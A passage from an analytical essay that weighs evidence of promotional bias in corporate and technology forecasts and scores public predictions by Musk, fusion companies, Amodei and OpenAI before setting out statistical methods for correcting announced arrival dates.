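| Fastest quarter | 197% | 387% | $5 million |

The quarter of companies projecting the fastest growth had barely started selling anything, which inflates percentage errors. A company that expects $20 million and sells $4 million has overshot by 400 per cent, though it missed by only $16 million. When Dambra and colleagues controlled for past revenue, the link between projected growth and the size of the miss weakened. They also warn that the fast and slow companies differed too much for the comparison to establish cause.

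Another problem is that companies announced three quarters of these mergers in 2020 and 2021, so a single bad spell for young technology companies could have caused many of the misses. These first-year results also probably understate the error in the full projections, because Blankespoor and colleagues found that companies were less likely to meet their longer forecasts.

Dambra and colleagues did find that small investors bought more shares when projected growth was higher, which gave companies a reason to exaggerate. Institutions showed no consistent response. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, a group of listeners who take forecasts literally is enough to give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate.

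### Two statements from the same analyst

The sharpest test of motive comes from stock analysts. Banks that help companies sell shares also employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy them. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared these analysts with analysts at other firms. Newly listed shares did worse when the recommendation to buy came from the bank that had handled the listing. This suggests salesmanship, though the analysts could have been sincerely too optimistic if the bank took the company on because its staff admired it.

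To distinguish promotion from sincere optimism, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compares an analyst's recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares with the same analyst's forecast of the company's earnings. An analyst who sincerely thinks too well of the company should be too positive in both, while one who is promoting the shares has reason to be more positive in the recommendation. Small investors tend to follow recommendations, so a favorable one brings in buyers. A high earnings forecast is less useful because the company's managers would rather have a target they can beat.

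The same logic applies to dates. Call an executive's two public forecasts *F*₁ and *F*₂ and her private belief *B*. Then

*F*₁ − *F*₂ = (*F*₁ − *B*) − (*F*₂ − *B*)

When a company leader gives two audiences different forecasts, sincere optimism can't explain the gap, however large that optimism is, because she holds the same belief both times. Suppose she tells a conference that a technology will arrive in 2028 and tells a lender, who will check, that it will arrive in 2031. If she really expects 2031 and it arrives in 2040, comparing the two forecasts reveals three years of promotion but can't detect the other nine years of error, which are an honest mistake. If she had told both audiences 2028, the comparison would have missed the three years of promotion too.

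Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts often combined overly positive recommendations with more restrained earnings forecasts, and did so more where their incentives conflicted with investors' interests. Sincere optimism alone does not easily explain this. An analyst can still honestly recommend a company with modest earnings if its shares are cheap, so the pattern across many analysts is better evidence of bias than a gap between one analyst's recommendation and forecast. Analysts may also forecast lower earnings than they expect as a favour to the company's managers, in which case the gap exaggerates how much they inflated their recommendations.

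### When exaggeration is hard to detect

Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, compared companies whose managers had different reasons to mislead. They used 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share, made by 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000. They assumed that investors find it harder to spot a misleading forecast when earnings are unpredictable, so they also rated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts.

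Rogers and Stocken found two biases in managers' forecasts when earnings were hard to predict. Companies in financial distress were more optimistic than healthy ones. Their managers have a reason to sound hopeful, since investors may otherwise replace them. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms were more pessimistic than those in other industries. High expected profits attract competitors, which gives managers in these industries a reason to play down their prospects.

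Ordinary optimism can explain why forecasts are too high, and the difficulty of forecasting can explain why errors are large, but neither easily explains why the direction of the error follows the manager's incentives. The result for distressed companies is the weaker of the two, because managers of a failing business may sincerely expect a recovery that doesn't come. In the 2005 published version, Rogers and Stocken also examined lawsuits and managers' trading in their own companies' shares as incentives, and again found that managers' willingness to misrepresent depended on how well the market could detect it.

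They found no evidence that forecasts below analysts' expectations were less biased than forecasts above them, which complicates the theory that listeners can trust unwelcome news. A manager who wants to discourage competitors has a reason to disappoint investors. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who says that AGI is far off may be telling an unwelcome truth or trying to keep rivals out.

Rogers and Stocken left an obvious incentive, the need to raise money, out of their study because Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found in 1995 that managers' forecasts were unbiased when their companies were raising money in the capital markets. Rogers and Stocken attribute this to the severe threat of lawsuits at such times. So companies that need money don't always exaggerate, and the SPAC results may be due as much to the weaker threat of lawsuits as to the need for money.

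### From revenue to arrival dates

None of these percentages converts directly into years of delay. Suppose a company forecasts next year's revenue 22 per cent too high, as in Collewaert's first sample. It will reach the forecast level about six months late if its revenue is growing by 50 per cent a year, and about two years late if the growth rate is 10 per cent. A new technology may not have any measure that grows steadily enough for this calculation. A self-driving system that handles 99 per cent of journeys could be one year or ten years from handling the rest.

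The figures are probably least reliable for the companies most like AI developers. A biotech company with no approved drug, or a SPAC target with almost no sales, is forecasting something that has never happened, like an AI executive who names a date for AGI. These companies' forecasts were wrong by hundreds of per cent on average, but a few extreme cases can produce averages that high, and nobody has separated the error due to promotion from the rest. An AI company with billions in revenue might forecast next year's sales fairly accurately and still be far wrong about AGI.

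Managers bias their forecasts more when listeners find it hard to detect, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AGI timelines. A revenue forecast for next year can be checked against an audited figure within months, while AGI dates are often distant and loosely defined. This suggests that promotional bias could be larger in AGI dates than in revenue forecasts, but it doesn't show how much larger.

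Longer horizons also leave more room for honest error. *Biases in Analysts' Multiyear Forecasted Income Statements, Balance Sheets, and Cash Flow* shows that stock analysts, who don't run the companies they cover, also make highly optimistic long-range earnings forecasts. Analysts have their own incentives, so they aren't a neutral comparison group, but their errors make it risky to blame all of a manager's long-range forecast error on the need to raise money.

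A long wait also makes a missed forecast harder to interpret. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, a study of forecasts from 2001 to 2009, points out that a company's circumstances may change in the three to five years before anyone can check its forecast. An AI executive who misses a predicted date could likewise blame, perhaps correctly, a chip shortage or a new regulation.

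## How technology leaders' dates have turned out

Audited accounts eventually show whether a revenue forecast was right, but nobody audits predictions of when a technology will arrive. The person scoring such a prediction has to decide what the speaker predicted, when it was due and what counts as success. A critic or a fan can bias any of these decisions, so it helps to set the scoring rules before looking at the outcomes.

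### Rules for scoring a public date

Later lists of forecasts tend to shorten the speaker's words, so this section starts with the original wording. In *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, Korosec (2015) quotes Musk as expecting "complete autonomy in approximately two years". He meant that the technology would be ready, and he expected regulators to take at least another year, or five years or more in some places. He also said he meant a car less likely to have an accident than a human driver. So the forecast was right only if, within about two years, Tesla had a car that could drive itself with fewer accidents than a human driver, whether or not regulators had approved it.

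The outcome must be checked with the same care. A Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab robotaxi for personal use* (2026), says that Tesla launched an unsupervised taxi service in Austin in June 2025. But InsideEVs (2025) found that safety staff were still riding in the cars months later, with a finger over an emergency switch. Anyone who scored Musk's forecast from the Reuters report alone would wrongly count it as correct.

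Goals and forecasts should be counted separately, because a missed goal is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a missed forecast is. For example, Korosec mentions Google's hope of commercialising its self-driving technology by 2020, which was a goal.

A fair record also includes correct forecasts and overly cautious ones, which are easy to overlook. Every year the LessWrong writer jessicata collects and grades predictions about AI. Most of those she graded for 2025 had overestimated progress, but she warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Lists of one executive's failed forecasts are biased in a similar way, because the people who compile them are looking for failures.

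Repeated statements by one person shouldn't count as separate tests. An executive who says "two years" in December, January and June has probably expressed one belief three times, so if it is wrong, it should count as one mistake.

When a forecast has a clear test, its slippage ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. If the event is overdue, the forecast is censored, meaning that only a minimum ratio is known, and that minimum rises every month. A forecast that isn't due yet gets no ratio.

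### Musk's self-driving dates

Musk's predicted date for a fully autonomous car moved earlier during 2015, then later in 2016. Korosec notes that in September 2014 he expected the technology in five or six years. By October 2015 he was saying about three years, according to Electrek (2015), and by December he was saying two. In January 2016 he tweeted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2016). He repeated the two-year timeline that June (Fortune, 2016), which moved the predicted date to mid-2018.

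At a TED event in April 2017, he said a Tesla should be able to drive from California to New York by November or December "with no controls touched in the entire journey", as Teslarati quoted him. Two years later he predicted a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In January 2025 he promised unsupervised paid rides in Austin that June. In October 2025 he expected to have no safety drivers in large parts of the city by the end of the year, according to investingLive's *Tesla shares drop 5.6% after earnings*. His latest full forecast for customers' own cars came in April 2026. "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter," he said, in Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for software that still needs an attentive driver.)

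The ratios in the table use the later end of any range Musk gave, which favours him. For unresolved forecasts, the wait is counted up to 21 November 2026.

| Statement | What Musk forecast | Due by | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Technology for a fully autonomous car in five or six years | September 2020 | Unresolved for general roads | At least 2.0 |
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | October 2018 | Unresolved | At least 3.6 |
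| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Unresolved | At least 5.4 |
| January 2016 | Summoning a car across the country in about two years | January 2018 | Unresolved | At least 5.4 |
| April 2017 | California to New York without touching the controls | December 2017 | Owners reported coast-to-coast drives around January 2026 | About 13 |
| April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | December 2020 | Unresolved | At least 4.4 |
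| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | Service began on time with safety staff; some rides without them from early 2026 | Between 2 and 3 |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin | December 2025 | Missed, but probably true by September 2026 | Above 1, at most about 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably" | December 2026 | Not yet due | None yet |

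Tesla now runs cars with nobody supervising them. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that by September the company had removed the safety monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. But the service covers only parts of six metropolitan areas, and the cars mostly keep to slower roads and avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). In 2015 Musk described software that worked "across a huge number of environments", so the forecasts of complete autonomy remain unresolved.

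A more generous scorer might accept any driverless service, however small. The December 2015 forecast would still be far off, because it gave two years and Tesla's first rides without safety staff came after about ten, a ratio of about 5. The September 2014 forecast would be about right if Musk meant the industry and not just Tesla. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, about six years after that forecast. It was Musk's most cautious forecast and his most accurate, but he had abandoned it within 13 months.

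Waymo's launch also met Google's hope of a commercial product by 2020, at least in one area. So the difficulty of self-driving explains why the technology isn't everywhere yet, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between Musk's dates and Tesla's results.

The forecast of a million robotaxis is the clearest miss. According to UA.News, Tesla's fleet had driven a total of nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026, which would be about two miles per car for a fleet of a million.

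The first three rows of the table also show why the ratios shouldn't be averaged. They concern much the same event, but the minimum ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.6 to 5.4, mainly because Musk shortened his forecast. The coast-to-coast drive has an even higher ratio, 13, because he gave himself only eight months. A one-month forecast that comes true after a year is eleven months late and has a ratio of 12, while a ten-year forecast that comes true after twenty years is ten years late and has a ratio of 2.

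These eight rows amount to only three separate tests. The five forecasts from 2014 to 2017 are versions of one belief about how fast Tesla's software would improve, the two from 2025 are about the same service in the same city, and the robotaxi forecast is the third test. If a forecaster is as likely to beat his dates as to miss them, eight misses in a row would happen by luck once in 256 times, but three would happen once in eight. The number of misses is therefore weaker evidence against luck than it seems, although luck still doesn't explain their size well.

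Musk's stated confidence also matters. In February 2019 he said that self-driving would be "feature complete" that year, adding, "I am certain of that." The quotation comes from flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile blog that attributes it to an investment firm's podcast. This forecast gets no ratio because "feature complete" has no agreed test. But someone who claims certainty can't blame a miss on bad luck, whereas the guess of April 2026 allowed for error.

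On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for customers' cars, and only in areas where the company's robotaxis already run. If that date holds, the ratio will be between 1.3 and 1.8. Musk then wrote in November that trials might start the next month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla may test customer-owned Robotaxis as early as next month, Musk says* (2026). Tesla also plans to deliver a few Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel, to private buyers in December. If even one Cybercab drives its owner around Austin before the year ends, the April guess will arguably be true, though most people who heard it were probably thinking of the Tesla they already owned.

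Musk said in April 2026 that cars with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, "simply do not have the capability" to drive unsupervised. Electrek notes that some owners of these cars paid for the software up to seven years ago. A slippage ratio counts every missed date as a delay, so it can't describe a product that will never arrive on the hardware the customer bought.

### Dates that Musk met

Musk's record looks better outside self-driving. In June 2018, Fortune (2018) listed the dates he had just given for Tesla's other plans. He expected Tesla to be making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that month, and it reached that rate in the last week of June, to within a few hours. He also expected a profit in the third quarter and a Model Y unveiling in March 2019, and both happened on time. The $35,000 Model 3 was due by the end of 2018 and went on sale two months late, a ratio of about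 1.3. Tesla never released the compact car he expected by mid-2023.

All the dates he met or nearly met were less than a year away when he set them, and they mostly concerned things a company can get done by hiring people, running extra shifts or booking a stage. By contrast, the compact car was five years away, and extra shifts could not make self-driving software work.

Musk also had strong reason to exaggerate about production, because Tesla badly needed investors' confidence in 2018 and they were watching Model 3 output. A weaker incentive therefore probably doesn't explain his better record there. Weekly production is much easier to check than progress towards autonomy, and managers exaggerate less when they expect to be caught. His record could be better because production is easier to forecast, because checking was stricter, or both.

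### Fusion

Fusion companies try to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. In August 2014, David Kirtley, who runs the fusion company Helion, told TechCrunch that within three years it could build a reactor that produced as much energy as it used. By November 2021 Helion hadn't claimed to have broken even, so that forecast already had a ratio of at least 2.4. That month it raised $500 million in a round led by Altman and promised to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it missed that date too.

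Helion's next major commitment is to start supplying Microsoft with power in 2028. That date hasn't arrived, so it counts neither for nor against the company. It may deserve a little more attention than Helion's earlier dates, because Kirtley has said the company will pay penalties if it fails to deliver.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival company, came closer to its forecast on a smaller goal. In March 2018, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said they hoped to develop a powerful new kind of magnet within about three years. They demonstrated it in September 2021, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 1.2. The reactor that needs those magnets has slipped further. In 2021 the company aimed to run it in 2025, but it later moved the date to 2027.

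As with Tesla, the companies' dates were closer for a part than for the finished system. A reactor needs every part to work, including ones that nobody has built yet, so a delay to any part delays the whole reactor. The company could also spend most of its money on the magnet. Two companies are too few to give a ratio for the industry, but they show that leaders other than Musk also miss their dates by a lot.

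### Musk on AI

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Jessicata grades this "mostly false", and adds that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to judge. They can beat specialists at some tasks but fail at others that a child can do. In January 2026 Musk said AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of that year, so he probably didn't think it had already happened.

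So the slippage ratio is above 1, but how far above depends on whether the best systems of 2026 meet the description, which people dispute. He had also said "probably", so we could conclude little from this one miss without his longer record.

He made a more definite forecast in 2025, when he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". That forecast's deadline is the end of 2026.

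### Amodei on code

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he thought a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" would arrive in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. The 90 per cent claim is a forecast, due by September 2025. The twelve-month claim is only about what was possible, because he said "may be", though it could easily be reported in headlines as a dated forecast.

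He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. So it would be unfair to grade him as if he had predicted that 90 per cent of programmers would be out of work by September.

In Amodei's forecast, "the code" could mean all the code written in the world, the code that companies actually use, or the code at firms like Anthropic. Jessicata grades the forecast "false in the relevant sense". She argues that lines of code are a poor measure because a simple script can produce any number of them, and she prefers to count the code that large technology companies merge, or accept into their working software. A commenter replied that lines are still the natural way to measure an amount of code and that Amodei may well have meant them, but he too thought Amodei was probably wrong.

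Anthropic's figures are close to the most favourable test of the forecast, because few companies have better access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or more reason to use it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. That was eight months after the deadline, and the share was apparently still below 90 per cent. By this measure, the ratio is at least 2.3, even if we allow Amodei the full six months.

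Amodei has judged his prediction more favorably, saying in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He may have been counting all the code Claude wrote, including drafts that nobody merged. The two figures could then both be correct, but outsiders can't check either one.

Amodei was too early, but he was much closer to what happened at his own company than anyone who expected little change. Anthropic says Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who predicted in March 2025 that it would reach 20 per cent by May 2026 would have been about 60 percentage points too low, while someone who predicted 90 per cent would have been at most ten points too high.

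In the same interview he said, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that in two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. That period runs to March 2029, so the forecast can't be graded yet. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both things happened, but people remember their good predictions better than their bad ones, so a recalled forecast belongs in the record only if someone can find the dated original.

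### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might "totally fail", so these were goals rather than forecasts. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. That gives a ratio of about 1.

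OpenAI's definition is fairly modest. Its "intern" does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people direct it and set the priorities. Many human interns work the same way. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Readers who heard "automated" in 2025 might have expected it to need less help.

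OpenAI set the goal, judged the result and benefits from the good news, so this forecast counts as correct only with reservations. An outside group could resolve those reservations by giving the system research tasks it hadn't seen and counting how often people had to step in. Even then, meeting the goal would be better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of how well its leaders forecast, since they also control the resources needed to meet it.

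### When progress came sooner

Anthropic's growth in 2026 surprised its own leaders. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at a rate of about 80-fold a year in the first quarter, when the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth. That rate means roughly tripling in a quarter, when the plan allowed for an increase of about 80 per cent.

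A company may sensibly plan for less growth than its leaders expect, because computing capacity is expensive and buying too much can bankrupt it. The plan therefore isn't quite a pessimistic forecast. One quarter's growth also may not last a year. But Amodei says the result surprised the company, which wouldn't have happened if he always overestimated his own business.

One forecast from inside the industry came true early. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this was about 12 hours. On that test, he was right with some four months to spare. (Someone who wouldn't trust an employee with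 a 50 per cent success rate might want a stricter test.)

Jessicata includes one of her own incorrect predictions. In 2023 she predicted that AI would still fail in 2025 at puzzles close to a particular word puzzle, and she graded this false because she had underestimated progress. She also credits Marcus with correctly forecasting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025. Neither of them runs an AI company, but readers can only tell whether critics are better guides than executives if both groups' forecasts are scored the same way.

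### Accuracy and motive

Musk's record is good evidence that his dates for self-driving were unreliable. It is weaker evidence about his AGI forecasts, few of which have come due, and weaker still about the forecasts of Amodei or Altman, whose own records are short and partly graded by themselves. A listener can reach these conclusions without knowing what any of them privately believed.

The record does much less to explain why the dates were early. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Musk is a promoter or a sincere optimist. If 90 per cent of promoters and 80 per cent of sincere optimists would have built up a record like his, the chance that he is a promoter rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. A listener who thinks that most sincere people would have learned from a decade of misses might lower the 80 per cent to 40, which would raise the chance to 69 per cent. The estimate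 depends almost entirely on how well sincere people learn from their misses, and counting more missed dates won't settle that.

Musk has assessed his own forecasts inconsistently. In 2018 he told shareholders that it would be wise to add some time to his dates. He said he names the date when he thinks something can happen but is "typically optimistic about these things", Fortune reported. That sounds like a sincere optimist giving best-case dates, though a promoter might also find it a useful disclaimer. In March 2025, however, he told Tesla staff that his predictions had "a pretty good track record", according to The Independent. He may have been thinking of rockets and factories, or he may not have been checking his predictions against what happened.

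Musk has a financial motive to make optimistic forecasts. In an article about the robotaxi launch, Fortune (2025) quotes an analyst who thought Tesla's market value could reach $2 trillion by the end of 2026 if things went well. Wayt (2025) notes in *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* that investors have pushed up the valuations of Musk's companies, which raises the stakes when he misses a deadline. But he had the same motive when he was right about Model 3 production, and there is an innocent explanation as well as a commercial one for why his forecast shortened from six years to two in 2014 and 2015. Tesla released its Autopilot driver-assistance software to customers in October 2015, and rapid early progress could have persuaded him that the rest would be quick.

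Stronger evidence would compare a public date with what people who had less reason to impress investors said at the same time, such as the account that Tesla's engineers gave to California's regulator. Elluswamy's date and Musk's November post don't allow that comparison, because Elluswamy was describing when customers' cars would join the service and Musk was describing a trial. Both men could have believed what they said.

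## How to correct a published date

A listener can correct a leader's date without deciding whether the leader is a promoter or a sincere optimist. If technologies have usually taken twice as long as their developers forecast, doubling the time in the next forecast allows for promotion, optimism and selection together. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, make a similar point about stock analysts. Analysts mostly choose which companies to cover and probably pick ones they like, so their ratings would be too high even if nobody pressured them. Investors should discount the ratings whatever the cause.

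The listener first turns the leader's statement into a probability distribution over dates. The listener then picks a set of similar past forecasts, works out how late they ran, adjusts that figure for the leader's own record, and combines the result with an independent forecast. Each step uses the same invented example, in which the head of a company says its technology is three years away.

### What "three years" means

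If she said three years, the technology can arrive at most three years early, but there is no limit to how late it can be. It therefore helps to use the logarithm of the wait, which treats a wait half as long as she forecast and one twice as long as equal errors. "Spread" below means the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. With a spread of 0.7, about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of two of the median.

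If three years is the leader's best guess, it is her median, and she thinks the technology is as likely to arrive before then as after. But if she said it "could arrive in as little as three years", she may think it has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving by then. In that case, with a spread of 0.8, her median would be about 8.4 years. A listener who mistook three years for her best guess and doubled it would get six years, which is still sooner than she expects. In the rest of the example, three years is her best guess.

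### Choosing similar cases

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a planning method called reference-class forecasting. He based it on advice from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to look at how similar projects turned out before considering what is special about one's own. The planner lists how far past projects of the same kind overran, then adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of a further overrun to a level the client accepts. If the client accepts an even chance, the planner adds the median overrun, and if the client is more cautious, the planner adds more.

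The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, uses a simpler version. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentages for officials to add to a project's estimated duration and capital cost when they have no better data of their own. The percentages come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past public projects.

| Type of project | Starting figure: duration | Starting figure: capital cost | After managing the risks: duration | After managing the risks: capital cost |
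|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% | 10% | 10% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% | 3% | 6% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% | 1% | 3% |
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% | 1% | 2% |

"Equipment and development" is the closest row to a new technology because it includes software and leading-edge projects. Applying its time figure would turn a three-year forecast into about 4.6 years. The row's cost figure is much larger than its time figure, perhaps because a developer who falls behind can spend more to catch up.

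The starting figures are the average overruns in the study, so many projects did worse, even though HM Treasury calls these figures "upper" values. They apply to projects that already had an outline business case, and HM Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need larger adjustments. A company that doesn't yet know how to build its product is at an earlier stage.

Officials can also reduce the uplift, which gives a project's supporters a way to avoid it. In one worked example, planners expect to finish a specialist hospital in 28 months. The full 39 per cent uplift raises the estimate to 38.9 months. The planners then claim credit for a proven design, an experienced contractor and a well-studied site, among other things, and the estimate falls to 36.3. If they convinced everyone that they had dealt with all the risks, it would fall to 28.6, almost the original figure. Planners who are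 too optimistic about the building may be just as optimistic about their precautions. The guidance therefore asks for independent checks on these claims, but the adjusted estimate still depends on those checks being honest.

The choice of class can matter more than any of this. Comparing the leader's technology with Musk's self-driving forecasts might turn three years into fifteen, while comparing it with Musk's production targets might leave it at three. Each comparison can sound reasonable to people who already like its answer. The listener should therefore write down what makes a case similar (such as a technology nobody has yet made work, from a company that was raising money) before looking at how those cases turned out. If two classes seem equally good, the listener should run the calculation with each and report both dates.

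### Forecasts that are still open

Suppose the listener finds eight past forecasts by eight different leaders. Five of the technologies have arrived, with slippage ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7. The other three are overdue and have already taken 2, 2.5 and 3 times as long as forecast.

With all eight cases in order, the middle two ratios are 1.5 and 1.7, so the median is 1.6. The listener doesn't need to know how the three unfinished cases will end, because their ratios are already above the middle two. Dropping them would lower the median to 1.2 and make the industry look fairly punctual, but they are unfinished because they are late. An average would be harder to calculate, and there would be no average if one of the technologies never arrived.

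An open case with a low minimum takes more work. Say a ninth forecast is only 10 per cent overdue, so its ratio is at least 1.1 and might end up on either side of the median. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which estimates survival times while some patients are still alive. It takes the ratios at which technologies arrived, from lowest to highest, and calculates what share of the cases still under observation arrived at each one. The ninth forecast counts as under observation up to 1.1 and then leaves the calculation. Including it raises the median to 1.7.

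This calculation works only if cases drop out of it for reasons unrelated to how late they would have been. When a company quietly abandons a product, the listener should count the forecast among the longest delays rather than as one still pending.

### One leader's record

The leader in the example has made three past forecasts, on separate subjects, with a typical ratio of 2.5. The listener has to choose between 2.5, which is based on her own record but only three cases, and 1.6, which is based on more cases, all from other people.

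The best answer lies in between, and its position depends on two spreads. One is how much a single leader's ratios vary from forecast to forecast, and the other is how much leaders differ from each other in their usual ratio. If every leader is much the same, three bad misses are probably bad luck. If leaders differ a lot, three misses say more about the person. With *n* past forecasts, the weight on her own record is

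*n* / (*n* + *s*² / *d*²)

where *s* is the spread within one leader's forecasts and *d* is the spread between leaders. Take *s* as 0.7 and *d* as 0.4. The weight is then 3/(3 + 3.06), or about a half, and halfway between 1.6 and 2.5 on a logarithmic scale is 2. With twelve past forecasts, her own record would get a weight of about 80 per cent.

Multiplying her three years by a ratio of 2 gives a median of six years. The spread around that median has to include both the variation in her forecasts and the uncertainty about her usual ratio, which together come to about 0.76. Rounding up to 0.8 allows a little for the chance that the chosen class is wrong.

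### Adding an independent forecast

An outside forecaster with no stake in the company gives a median of ten years and is less sure, with a spread of 0.9. To combine the two, the listener weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread:

weight on the corrected date = (1/0.8²) / (1/0.8² + 1/0.9²) ≈ 0.56

ln *T* ≈ 0.56 × ln 6 + 0.44 × ln 10 ≈ 2.02, so *T* ≈ 7.5 years

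The combined spread is about 0.6, which gives an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 16 years. The median is quite sensitive to the slippage ratio. A ratio of 1 would have given a median of about 5.1 years, and a ratio of 4 about 11.

The weights assume that the errors in the two forecasts are independent. If the outsider has been reading the leader's interviews, the errors will partly overlap, and agreement between the forecasts should add less confidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the median hardly changes, at 7.3 years, but the 80 per cent range widens to about 3 to 19 years.

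Precision weighting can also make a very early arrival seem less likely than either forecast does alone. The corrected date gives a 19 per cent chance that the technology arrives within the three years the leader named, and the outsider's forecast gives 9 per cent. The combined distribution gives only 6 per cent, because it treats the two forecasts as measurements that together narrow the range of likely dates. If they are instead rival theories, one of which may be badly wrong, the listener can average their probabilities. With the same weights, averaging gives nearly the same median but a 15 per cent chance of arrival within three years. It is probably the better method for someone preparing for an early arrival.

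The corrected date also changes as time passes. If the technology hasn't arrived after five years, the early part of the distribution is ruled out, and the median moves from 7.5 years after the original statement to about 9.1. Honest forecasters can therefore keep moving a date later even if they have learned only that the technology hasn't arrived yet.

### When the leader would say it anyway

Now suppose the leader would say "three years" whatever she believed. An outside forecast gives an even chance that the technology arrives within ten years. Since she would say "three years" whether or not it was going to arrive by then, her statement leaves that chance at one half. It also leaves the chance of arrival by any other date unchanged, so the listener still has the outside forecast, with its even chance at ten years.

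In intermediate cases, where her statements follow her beliefs only loosely, the spread around the corrected date should be wider. Widening the spread from 0.8 to 1.6 moves the combined median from 7.5 years to 8.8, and widening it to 3 moves the median to 9.6.

Forecasts that slip by a regular ratio may still carry little information. Imagine an industry whose leaders always say "three years" and whose technologies take around six. The median ratio of actual to forecast time is 2, and the spread may be modest, but doubling the forecast only gives the usual time for such technologies, which a good outside forecaster already knew. The test is whether longer forecasts came before longer waits. If "two years" and "eight years" were followed by similar waits, the number the leader chose means very little.

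### Known and uncertain motives

Accounting researchers have studied how much weight a biased statement deserves when listeners aren't sure of the speaker's motives. The standard model comes from Fischer and Verrecchia's 2000 paper *Reporting Bias*, and Nguyen's 2015 Stanford slides on the paper, also titled *Reporting Bias*, give the derivation. In the model, a manager sees a noisy sign of what the company is worth and issues a report, which she can inflate, though doing so harms her. Investors know how much it harms her but not how much she wants to move the share price.

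Translated into dates, with everything normally distributed, the listener's best estimate is

*m* + *w* (*r* + *μ* − *m*), where *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *σₙ*² + *σ_b*²)

Here *m* is the wait the listener expected beforehand, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that expectation. *r* is the wait the leader states, and *μ* is the average number of years leaders subtract from the wait. *σₙ* is the standard deviation of the leader's honest error, and *σ_b* is the standard deviation of the number of years subtracted.

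Suppose the listener expected ten years, with a standard deviation of three. The leader says four, and leaders take two years off their forecasts on average. For simplicity, assume she makes no honest errors. If every leader takes off exactly two years, *w* is 1, and the listener adds two years and believes six. If the amount varies between leaders with a standard deviation of three years, *w* falls to one half. The listener still adds two years, but then moves only halfway from ten to six and ends at eight. A listener can correct for a known bias without losing information, but uncertainty about the bias makes the statement less informative.

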